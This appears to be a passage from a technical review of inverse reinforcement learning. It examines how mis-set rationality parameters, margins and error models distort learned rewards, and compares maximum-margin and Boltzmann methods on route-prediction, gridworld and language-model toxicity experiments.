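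In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) apply the same rescaling argument to a learner that carries a reward over to new environments. They still find a loss, because they score policies by reward plus a bonus for randomness. A robot that plans with that bonus and the rescaled reward acts exactly as randomly as the demonstrator, which is too random or not random enough by this measure. The loss grows at most with the square of β_D/β_L − 1, and more demonstrations don't remove it. A robot that takes the best action avoids this loss.

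### When the scale matters

The argument fails if something else in the model fixes the size of the rewards, such as a limit on how large they can be. Measured relative to the back lanes, the driver's three routes are worth 5, 4 and 0. Suppose the learner correctly limits every reward to between 0 and 5, but assumes a β of 0.2 when the real value is 1. Matching the driver's choices would require rewards of 25, 20 and 0, but the best fit within the limits is 5, 1.5 and 0.

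The learned rewards still rank the routes correctly, but they make the main road look much worse than it is. Suppose the motorway is closed half the time, and anyone who finds it closed ends up on the back lanes. Heading for the motorway is then worth 2.5 on average, compared with 4 for the main road. But the learned reward for the main road is only 1.5, so the planner chooses the motorway. Assuming too high a β would not cause this problem, because the learned rewards would be smaller and fit within the limits. Villin and colleagues' argument also requires the rescaled reward to stay within the bound they set.

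Knowing part of the reward also fixes its scale. Suppose a learner is told that each extra minute lowers the driver's reward by 1, and must infer the value of scenery. The driver takes a scenic road 73% of the time, although it takes two minutes longer. At the correct β of 1, the scenic road's reward is higher by 1, so the scenery is worth 3. A learner that assumes a β of 0.5 infers a difference of 2 and values the scenery at 4, and more data would only make it more certain of this wrong value. It would then recommend an equally scenic road that takes 3.5 minutes longer, even though the driver would prefer the faster, plainer road.

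A single β can also be wrong because people are more careful in some places than in others. Suppose that at a junction in town, the better road has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the driver, with a β of 2, takes it 88% of the time. At a junction in the country, the better road's reward is 1.5 higher, but the driver is tired there, with a β of 0.5, and takes it only 68% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 everywhere infers differences of 2 in town and 0.75 in the country. It still picks the better road at each junction, but if roadworks force it to take the worse road at one of them, it does so in the country and loses 1.5 instead of 1.

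Priors cause trouble mainly when data are scarce. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, halving the assumed β has the same effect on the relative sizes of the learned rewards as dividing the prior's variance by four. Suppose a driver has equally strong preferences at two junctions and takes the better road 90% of the time at both, but the record contains 90 choices at the first and 10 at the second. If the prior has a variance of 1, the MAP estimates of the better road's reward advantage at the two junctions are 1.97 and 1.24 at β = 1, and 2.94 and 0.39 at β = 0.1. A low β therefore makes the learned preferences depend heavily on how often the driver visited each junction. It also stops the learner from drawing strong conclusions from a few choices, which can be an advantage.

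### Two tests of a wrong β

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested their Bayesian method with wrong values of β in small grids. They chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained a learner assuming each value on demonstrators with each value. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They then compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the truly best action in situations the learner hadn't seen.

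When demonstrations were few, the learner did best if it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they were. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it. This fits the use of a fixed Gaussian prior in these grids, since a prior has more influence when data are scarce. The wrong β did more than change the scale of the learned reward, because otherwise the learner would have matched the demonstrator's probabilities at every assumed value. But the test doesn't show how much worse a robot would have acted, since a learner can give the best action too little probability and still rank it first.

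Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, measured the error in the reward itself. They simulated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players follow the Boltzmann rule. The learner used 10,000 observations to estimate five reward weights, which formed a vector of length 1. The real β was 0.5, which they give as a temperature (1/β) of 2.

The rescaling formula predicts that assuming a β of 1 will halve the weights and assuming 0.25 will double them. The last column of the table shows the predicted total error, which combines the error from this rescaling with the random error found at the correct β, assuming the random error's direction is unrelated to the weights.

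| Assumed β | Average error found | Error predicted by rescaling and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 0.25 | 1.045 | 1.038 |

Almost all the extra error is therefore an error of scale, which would not change the order of the payoffs. Virk and colleagues say the results show that the learner has to estimate the temperature, which is true if someone needs to know how large the payoffs are. Their own method estimates the temperature with an error of 0.124, but only by replacing an assumption about how reliable the players are with one about the length of the weight vector, which sets the size of the payoffs. When they set that length wrong by factors from 0.1 to 10, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, while the direction of the weights stayed accurate.

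### Wrong margins and penalty weights

The size of the margin in MMP plays a similar role to β. Doubling every margin exactly doubles the learned reward with squared slack, and does the same with linear slack if the designer also doubles C. A margin that is too large or too small everywhere therefore usually does little harm.

The relative sizes of the margins matter much more. In the earlier example of the missed turning, the driver cares about minutes saved and scenery, and the learner sees a single trip by the main road. The table shows the rewards it learns with different margins when C is high enough to remove all slack.

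| Margin over motorway | Margin over back lanes | Learned rewards (motorway, main road, back lanes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10, 11, 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 18, 19, 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 22, 25, 24 |

If the main road closes, the planner takes the motorway under the second set of margins and the back lanes under the third. The driver has said nothing about either route, so the choice depends on which routes the designer assumed were alike. The driver's real rewards are 10, 9 and 5, so the third set would lead the planner to choose the worse route.

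Setting C too low has much the same effect as setting too strong a prior. At the two junctions, the driver chose correctly 90% of the time, but 90 choices were recorded at one and 10 at the other. With linear slack, a margin of 1 and a separate weight for each junction, the learned leads at C = 1 are 0.72 and 0.08. Both reach 1 only when C is at least 12.5. Below that, the learner treats the junction with less data as less important.

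### Errors that ignore the stakes

The Boltzmann model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but some errors don't depend on the stakes. A driver can press the wrong button on a satnav just as easily before a long journey as before a short one.

Suppose a driver choosing between two roads picks at random 1% of the time, whatever is at stake, and otherwise always takes the better road. Half of the random picks are also the better road, so the driver takes it 99.5% of the time. The better road's reward is higher by 10 at one fork and by 0.1 at another. If each fork has its own weight in the reward, fitting the Boltzmann model gives a difference of ln(0.995/0.005)/β = 5.29/β at both forks. Hinge loss with a margin of 1 gives a difference of 1 at both.

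These choice frequencies don't depend on the size of the reward gap between the options, so no method, including slack variables and the Boltzmann model, can use them to tell the important choice from the trivial one. But the Boltzmann model still estimates the size of the gap from them, even though they contain no information about it.

Shared features can supply the missing information, since the learner may know that the better road saves 10 minutes at the major fork and 0.1 minutes at the minor one. With equal numbers of choices at each fork and β = 1, fitting the Boltzmann model gives a minute saved a value of 0.83. Hinge loss gives it a value of 10, which is enough to meet the margin at both forks. A planner using either value chooses the right roads, but the Boltzmann model predicts that the driver will choose the better road only 52% of the time at the minor fork, when the actual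 figure is 99.5%.

A rare mistake at an important fork can do more damage. The next table compares the penalty for one mistake under different models, with β = 1 and a margin of 1. The slip model is correct for this driver. The mixture gives 99% of the probability to the Boltzmann model and splits the remaining 1% equally between the two roads.

| Regret of the mistake | Log loss | Linear slack | Squared slack | Slip model | Mixture |
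|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 5.30 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 2 | 4 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 11 | 121 | 5.30 | 5.29 |

A Boltzmann demonstrator would make a mistake with a regret of 10 about once in 22,000 choices, while this driver makes one once in 200. A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors therefore changes the reward far too readily to explain such a mistake. Linear slack has nearly the same problem because its penalty also grows in proportion to regret, and squared slack is worse.

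Assuming the wrong kind of error can even reverse the learned preference. Suppose a driver saves 0.1 minutes on each of 50 choices, then makes one slip that wastes 10 minutes. If the reward has a single weight for minutes saved, the Boltzmann model gives it a weight of −0.11, linear slack gives −0.1 and squared slack gives −0.05, so all three imply that the driver wants to waste time. In all three, a choice affects the weight more when more minutes are at stake, and it takes more than 100 of the small correct choices to outweigh the slip. Under the slip model, a positive weight makes this record far more probable than a negative one, which would require 50 slips instead of one. Any one driver is unlikely to produce such a record, but a large data set can contain many important decisions that someone made only once.

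The mixture in the last column fixes this by capping the penalty. It behaves like the Boltzmann model for small mistakes, but its penalty for a large one never exceeds 5.30. The method that Beliaev, Shih and colleagues used to copy demonstrators of varying expertise has a similar form. In slack methods, a designer can cap the hinge loss, as Liu proposed for classification. With either cap, however, the learner can get stuck in a poor local solution.

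Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, developed a more flexible Boltzmann model for data in which most actions are reliable but a few are badly wrong. Their examples include taxi drivers who take long detours to raise the fare. They multiply the Q-values for each recorded action by its own reliability α, between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model, but when α is near 0, the model treats the action as a random choice, so it has almost no influence on the inferred reward.

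The learner has to infer all these reliabilities, so the prior matters. Zheng, Liu and Ni write each reliability as α = exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps most actions at full reliability, and the tails allow a few to drop close to zero. A Gaussian prior would make such low reliabilities too unlikely, so large mistakes would still distort the inferred reward. With the Laplace prior, the learner can largely ignore a mistake with regret r once γ is roughly √(ln r), which is 1.5 for a regret of 10 and 2.6 for a regret of 1,000. The prior's penalty for ignoring a mistake therefore rises very slowly with its regret.

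Training alternates between estimating the reliabilities under the current reward and using them to improve the reward. Zheng and colleagues report that the method learned rewards significantly more accurately than earlier methods on simulated data and real vehicle routes. The method assumes that bad actions are rare. If most of the taxi drivers took detours, it would treat the detours as reliable and the honest trips as mistakes.

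### When people make the same mistake every time

Systematic errors don't average out, so more data makes a learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose someone who wants to quit smoking still smokes on 70% of days. Slack-variable and Boltzmann methods both rank smoking above not smoking. After 100 days at that rate, the observed choices are about 3,700 times as likely under the best-fitting Boltzmann model that ranks smoking first as under the best-fitting one that ranks it second.

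With more than two options, the methods can tolerate different amounts of systematic error. Hinge loss with a constant margin reliably finds the best option only if the person chooses it more than half the time. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) credits Skalse and Abate with the condition for the Boltzmann model. With unlimited data, the model finds the right set of best policies only if the person takes the best actions more often than any others. If road A were the best road, the earlier driver who took it on 40% of trips and the other two on 30% each would meet the Boltzmann condition but not the hinge loss condition.

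The reason is simple when the reward can take any form. The Boltzmann model can match any set of action probabilities π(a | s) that are all above zero, by setting

Q(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s)

The most common action in each state gets the highest Q-value, and the learner can then calculate the reward that these Q-values imply. An optimal planner using this reward takes the most common action everywhere, so it acts correctly only if that action is the best one in each state. When features restrict the reward, the model may not be able to match the demonstrator's action probabilities, and the planner may then act wrongly even if the most common action is always the best one.

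Skalse and Abate turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. They call a model robust to an error if a learner using that model, with unlimited data from a demonstrator who errs in that way, always finds a reward equivalent to the real one. They prove that this happens exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some equivalent reward. They also require the demonstrator's behaviour to be possible under the model, which rules out the Boltzmann model if there is an action the demonstrator never takes.

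How wrong the Boltzmann model can safely be about the demonstrator depends on when two rewards count as equivalent. If they only need to have the same best policies, the model tolerates any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often. If they must put all policies in the same order, it tolerates only a wrong β. Of the changes to a reward that preserve this order, potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes leave Boltzmann behaviour unchanged, and only rescaling alters it. The rescaling can differ between rewards, so the model tolerates a person who is more careful throughout an important task than throughout a trivial one, but not a driver who is careful in town and careless in the country.

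Skalse and Abate also show that if a learner isn't robust when given all of the demonstrator's action probabilities, it won't become robust when given only something calculated from them, such as average feature counts.

Their results cover strict optimality, Boltzmann models and maximum causal entropy, but not slack. The framework needs a rule for predicting how a person with a given reward will behave, and MMP has no such rule for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The closest equivalent for slack is the majority condition.

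An arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can also make the inferred reward parameters almost arbitrarily wrong. Hong and colleagues showed this in 2023 for problems with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle, in a result cited by Schwarzer and colleagues.

A simpler example with two roads shows one way this can happen. If a driver takes the worse road on 0.5% of trips, the Boltzmann model infers a lead of 5.3/β for the better road. If the driver takes the worse road on one trip in a million, the inferred lead is 13.8/β. The driver's behaviour changes on fewer than one trip in 200, but the inferred lead more than doubles because the logarithm is steep near zero. Hinge loss gives a lead of 1 in both cases, although its lead jumps when the driver takes the two roads almost equally often.

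### Why observation alone cannot correct a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner that observes only behaviour cannot correct for systematic error by learning the bias together with the reward. They also argue that if a sensible account of a person's wants and biases fits the behaviour, another account of about the same complexity also fits it but has exactly the opposite reward.

Building on work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy a robot follows, there is some reward under which its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, is at least half the worst possible. Suppose one of two roads is worth 1 and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which. If it always takes the same road, its regret could be 2, the worst possible. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of 1, and no policy guarantees less. Watching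 people does not improve this guarantee if their planner could be anything.

The result applies to slack variables as much as to Boltzmann models. Someone who always does the opposite of what they want has no regret under the reversed reward. Slack can therefore be zero even when the learned reward is completely wrong, so a good fit can't confirm that the demonstrator was nearly optimal.

Schwarzer and colleagues use data from people whose rewards are already known to supply the information that behaviour alone can't provide. Their training data contain many tasks, each with examples of behaviour and the true rewards of some states. One neural network turns the behaviour into a description of the task, and another uses this description to predict the reward of any state. For the smoker, such data could include other people known to want to quit and how often they smoke. The learner can then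 infer that someone who smokes often may still want to quit, without anyone writing down a model of temptation.

Under standard assumptions, the method's predictions provably approach the best possible ones as the amount of data grows. The method still assumes that people observed later err in the same way as those in the training data. Its two stages use neither slack nor a Boltzmann likelihood.

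### Setting a limit on regret

The regret limits that Kim and colleagues use work the same way whether regret comes from random slips, a bad habit or a lack of skill. But the limits must be high enough, because the guarantees assume that they don't exclude any reward the learner should recover.

Limits that are too high do less harm than limits that are too low. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the largest regret that the truly best policy could have under any reward still in the set. They prove that this regret can't exceed a demonstrator's distance from the best policy plus that demonstrator's limit. For the expert who chooses the better of two actions 95% of the time, the distance is 0.05 for each action, or 0.1 in total. With the correct limit of 0.05, the bound is therefore 0.15, while the actual largest regret is 0.053. Doubling the limit raises the bound to 0.2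 and the largest regret to 0.105. A limit below 0.05 would exclude the real reward if the better action's reward is higher by 1, the largest difference their scaling allows.

A second theorem requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's regret limit rules it out. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. The remaining uncertainty can be as large as the gap between a demonstrator's limit and their real regret, so this works best when the limits are tight. A group of poor demonstrators can therefore reveal the right reward, but only if someone knows fairly precisely how poor they are.

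The smoker example shows how the method handles a bias. Let k be the value of not smoking minus the value of smoking, on a scale from −1 to 1. If this person strongly wants to quit (k = 1), smoking on 70% of days gives a regret of 0.7. With a regret limit of 0.7, every value of k remains possible, so the learner can't tell whether the person wants to quit. With a limit of 0.3, the learner rules out every k above 0.43, including the true value. A Boltzmann model or a slack objective would instead infer that the person prefers smoking.

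Kim and colleagues criticize both maximum entropy IRL with fixed inverse temperatures and methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators. They prove that both can keep a fixed error even when the error bound for regret limits is arbitrarily close to zero. They don't prove this for slack, but ordinary slack also adds up the shortfalls of all the demonstrators, so enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one.

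## Which method has done better on the same data?

Boltzmann models have usually beaten maximum margin planning (MMP) when researchers trained both on the same demonstrations. They led by a few percentage points in predicting people's routes and by much more in one small simulation. On pairs of language-model outputs, which did better depends on the measure. But these studies changed more than the error model, and none varied how often or how badly the demonstrators erred. The 2007 tests of Bayesian IRL and the Crusher trials don't settle the question either, because neither compared the two families.

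The comparisons from 2008 to 2023 are history by now, but they include the only ones in which MMP itself competes.

### Predicting drivers' routes, 2008 and 2023

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

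| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann over actions, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy matched 3.5 points more of the distance than MMP, and it got about 475 more trips at least 90% right. The planner used for prediction can't explain the gap, because all the models in the table predict the cheapest route under their own costs. Most of the gain doesn't depend on comparing whole paths either, since the action model already achieves 2.45 of the 3.5 points. (If the action model instead predicts its single most probable route, it matches 77.30%.)

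Other differences could still account for some of the gap. Ziebart and colleagues trained maximum entropy on a restricted set of reasonably good paths, with an algorithm that limits the weights. They don't report the margin or penalty weight they gave MMP, so it's unclear how much they tuned it. They also removed the noisiest trips, which would test a model of error most severely.

MMP gives no probabilities, but the two Boltzmann models do. The average log-probability of a route was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the action model, so a typical route was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy. If maximum entropy assigned probability only to reasonably good paths, though, it had an advantage over the action model, which gives some probability to every turn.

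Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compared the methods again on a far larger scale, with 360,000 test routes from nine metropolitan areas. It trained each method with four kinds of reward model, all starting from the same hand-tuned costs. The table gives the percentage of driving routes that each method predicted exactly. The hand-tuned costs scored 42.7%.

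| Reward model | MMP | Boltzmann over actions | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| One number per road segment | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| Network plus one number per segment | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

Maximum entropy leads MMP in every row, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The lead is 1.7 to 2.7 points for mopeds and scooters. With this many routes, sampling error would rarely produce a difference above 0.2 points, so the ranking is reliable for these settings.

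The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of error model. Giving MMP a separate number for each road segment raised its score by 6.1 points, while with a linear reward, switching from MMP to maximum entropy raised the score by 2.8. The per-segment numbers can correct errors in the map, such as a gate that is never closed but makes a road look private. With these numbers, most of the gap between MMP and maximum entropy also disappeared, which suggests that MMP did worse with the simpler rewards partly because they couldn't explain some demonstrations.

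The receding-horizon method from the same paper allows for imperfect choices over H steps. With a linear reward, the score rises from 42.4% at H = 0 (MMP) to 45.2% at H = 1 (the action model). The best finite horizon gives 45.5%, and H = ∞ (maximum entropy) gives 45.2% again. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes between H = 0 and H = 1, when the method starts to allow for a mistake in a single action. That change also removes the margin, so the result can't show whether MMP did worse because it had no probabilities or because it had a margin.

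Another problem is that only MMP had a constant, slightly larger than the margin, added to the cost of every road segment. This was presumably to keep costs positive once the planner received its bonus for straying from the demonstration. Such a constant penalizes routes made of many short segments, and the average drive had about 100 segments. The tuning otherwise seems fair, since the researchers tried three margins for MMP and three temperatures for the Boltzmann models. With a linear reward, MMP's predicted routes overlapped less with the drivers' routes (65.3%) than did routes predicted from the hand-tuned costs it started with (68.2%). Slack may explain why training made MMP worse, but so may the constant or the range of margins.

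The data are also a weak test of how well the methods handle human error. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length, and say they made a significant effort to exclude noisy and suboptimal routes. The remaining trips came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, so Google Maps had probably suggested many of the demonstrated routes.

Maximum entropy was slow to train, and its loss sometimes jumped when rewards came close to zero, where the normaliser can become infinite. MMP avoids both problems because it needs only a shortest-path search. A model with a horizon of 10 trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and predicted routes slightly better. Maximum entropy's probabilities can also be poor. The version with one number per segment had an average log loss of 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the linear version, even though it predicted more routes correctly.

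### Simulations with a known reward, 2011

Nobody knows the taxi drivers' real reward, so the route tests can only measure prediction. Choi and Kim generated random rewards on grids, simulated a demonstrator for each and measured the regret of the learned policy under the real reward. On a 24-by-24 grid with 36 features, the regret was 10.74 for MMP, 0.33 for maximum entropy and 0.16 for a Boltzmann MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior. This is by far the widest gap in any of the comparisons, but the demonstrators were optimal, so it doesn't show which method handles mistakes better.

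Choi and Kim attribute MMP's result to the small amount of data, which was 10 trajectories of 50 steps. Another possible cause is that their formula for a demonstration's value counts only the 50 recorded steps, while the value of the best policy covers an endless run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 50 steps carry only about 40% of the total weight of an endless run. If their version of MMP used this formula, even a perfect demonstration would seem much worse than the best policy wherever rewards are positive. The Boltzmann likelihood doesn't have this problem because it compares the actions available at each step.

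On the same grid, MMP and the MAP estimate had similar errors in the weights, 0.85 and 0.83, although one policy was nearly perfect and the other was poor. Choi and Kim state that the true weights had a variance of 0.1. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, a learner that returned zero for all d weights would have an error of about 0.1√d. The table compares that figure with the errors they report.

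| Features | All-zero weights | MMP weight error | MAP weight error | MMP regret | MAP regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 10.74 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 13.58 | 0.41 |
| 144 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 16.32 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 10.59 | 0.77 |
| 576 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 2.40 | 13.72 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 8.87 | 0.87 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. Both methods probably learned weights near zero, and the MAP estimate's small weights happened to point in a useful direction while MMP's did not. The weight error doesn't reflect this difference because it mostly measures the size of the weights. On the first grid, maximum entropy had a weight error of 6.05, seven times MMP's, but its regret was about a thirtieth of MMP's.

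The prior explains little of MMP's poor result. Choi and Kim gave MMP and this MAP estimate the same Gaussian prior, and a MAP estimate with a uniform prior had a regret of only 0.13 on the first grid. The margin could matter more, but they don't state MMP's margin in the main text. The version of MMP in their theorem has no margin, and using that version here would explain the near-zero weights.

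Also in 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun tested both families on demonstrators who did make mistakes, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their own method, GPIRL, combines the maximum entropy model with a reward that need not be a weighted sum of features. They compared it with ordinary maximum entropy, MMP and several other margin methods. To avoid favouring the Boltzmann models, they planned the best deterministic policy under each learned reward and measured its regret under the true reward. They repeated the measurement in new environments to check whether each method had learned the demonstrator's reward or had only fitted one map.

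One task was a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. Squares near an object of the first colour were bad, unless they were also near an object of the second colour, which made them good. The other task was a highway simulator, where the aim was to drive as fast as possible but, when close to a police vehicle, never at more than twice the speed of traffic. People provided some of the highway demonstrations, which makes that task unusually informative because the errors were human but the researchers knew the intended reward.

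MMP consistently did worse than GPIRL, maximum entropy and a third method called FIRL, so Levine and colleagues left it out of their graphs and put its scores in supplementary tables. MMP and maximum entropy were both at a disadvantage because they used linear rewards, while the rewards to be learned were nonlinear. But MMPBoost and LEARCH, two other margin methods that can learn nonlinear rewards, also did worse than linear maximum entropy. This is the best evidence in any of the comparisons that the error model itself affects performance.

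This comparison has two weaknesses. The simulated demonstrators followed the maximum entropy model exactly, so the Boltzmann learners started with the correct model of the demonstrators' errors. Also, FIRL is a margin method that assumes an optimal demonstrator, so the results don't cleanly favour Boltzmann methods over margin methods. FIRL did show the expected weakness on the coloured grid, where it learned an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes were optimal.

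Levine and colleagues found that GPIRL performed about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones, and inferred that its error model describes human mistakes reasonably well. This is encouraging, but similar scores could also mean that the people made few serious mistakes or that such mistakes had little effect on the scores.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Learning from Failures* compared a hinge loss and a log loss on the same data. The data came from small language models and copies of them trained to be less toxic. Each model and its copy produced one output for each of 20,000 prompts, and the detoxified copy's output was labelled as the preferred one. A small neural network learned a reward from these pairs, using either a hinge loss with a margin of 0.8 or a log loss with a temperature of 1. The table gives the results for one of the models, Pythia-410M.

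| Measure | Hinge loss | Log loss | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.747 | 0.760 | Log loss |
| AUC | 0.894 | 0.885 | Hinge loss |
| STARC distance from the real reward | 0.686 | 0.709 | Hinge loss |

F1 measures how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic outputs at a chosen cut-off. AUC needs no cut-off, because it is the probability that the reward scores a random non-toxic output above a random toxic one. STARC compares the learned scores with those of the toxicity classifier used in training, after removing differences in scale and offset. Lower STARC values are better. The hinge loss therefore ranked the outputs slightly better, while the log loss separated them better at the cut-off the researchers set.

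One would expect a near tie. With only two options, the hinge loss avoids the problem it has when no option has a majority, and the normaliser doesn't have to sum over a large set of alternatives. The comparison is cleaner than the older ones because it holds the network and the data fixed, but it tests only one margin and one temperature. It also involves no planning, so it provides little evidence about driving or robot control.

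The ranking changed when the researchers added their own technique, which puts extra weight on pairs that the reward gets wrong or nearly wrong. They tested two ways of finding those pairs, and log loss did better on all three measures with both. Whether hinge or log loss does better can thus depend on how the rest of the training treats difficult examples. According to the paper's text, the version that finds difficult pairs without labels had the lowest STARC distance, but in the paper's table that version had the highest distances, 0.850 and 0.822, and the version with labels had the lowest.

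One experiment in the appendix comes close to varying demonstration quality. The researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and changed the share in which a non-toxic output beat a toxic one. All the methods recovered the reward less accurately when that share was low. But most of the replacement pairs compared two non-toxic outputs, so they were uninformative rather than mistaken.

The 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which regret limits clearly beat maximum entropy, are less closely related to this comparison. Their language-model version uses a penalty of max(0, regret − ε)², where ε is the regret allowed to that demonstrator. This is squared slack with a margin of −ε, so the method penalizes a demonstration only when its regret exceeds ε.

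Maximum entropy had neither the allowances nor the baseline policy that the other method used. It was also at a disadvantage in the grid experiment because every method had to choose non-negative rewards that summed to one across 2,000 combinations of square and action. At β = 1, the model picks an action 90% of the time only if its Q-value is 3.6 higher than those of four equally poor alternatives. With so little total reward, the model could hardly represent demonstrators who followed fixed plans, and a higher β would have helped. The gaps in the demonstrators' knowledge may still explain most of the failure, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

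### The missing experiment

A fair test would vary the amount and kind of demonstrator error and keep everything else the same. The task by Levine and colleagues could be a starting point, because it has a known reward, new environments for testing and a measure that doesn't favour either family. They varied the numbers of demonstrations and distracting colours, and varying β in the simulated demonstrators as well would take little extra work. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested 121 combinations of noise and bias, but the results they report for these combinations compare one Boltzmann method with another.

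A fair test would give each learner the same features, planner, data, penalty on large weights and number of tuning attempts. It would also include softmax-margin, the loss that adds MMP's margin to a Boltzmann model, because the Google Maps comparison changed both the margin and the type of maximum (hard or soft) at once. If softmax-margin did as well as log loss, the soft maximum would explain why MMP did worse, but if it did as badly as MMP, the margin would be the cause.

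Such a test could check a prediction of the theory. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses among three roads, one of which is worth 1 more than each of the others. The demonstrator takes the best road with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 2), which is below one half when β is less than ln 2, or about 0.69. With plenty of data, a separate reward for each road and a constant margin, MMP should identify the best road when β is above ln 2 and learn equal rewards for all three when β is below it. Log loss should identify the best road at any β above zero, although it would need more data as β fell.

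The kind of error should matter as much as the amount. Log loss and linear slack should do about equally badly when demonstrators make habitual mistakes or slips that are equally likely whatever the stakes. When demonstrators differ in skill, a Boltzmann model with a separate β for each person should do better, if the skilled ones are consistent enough.
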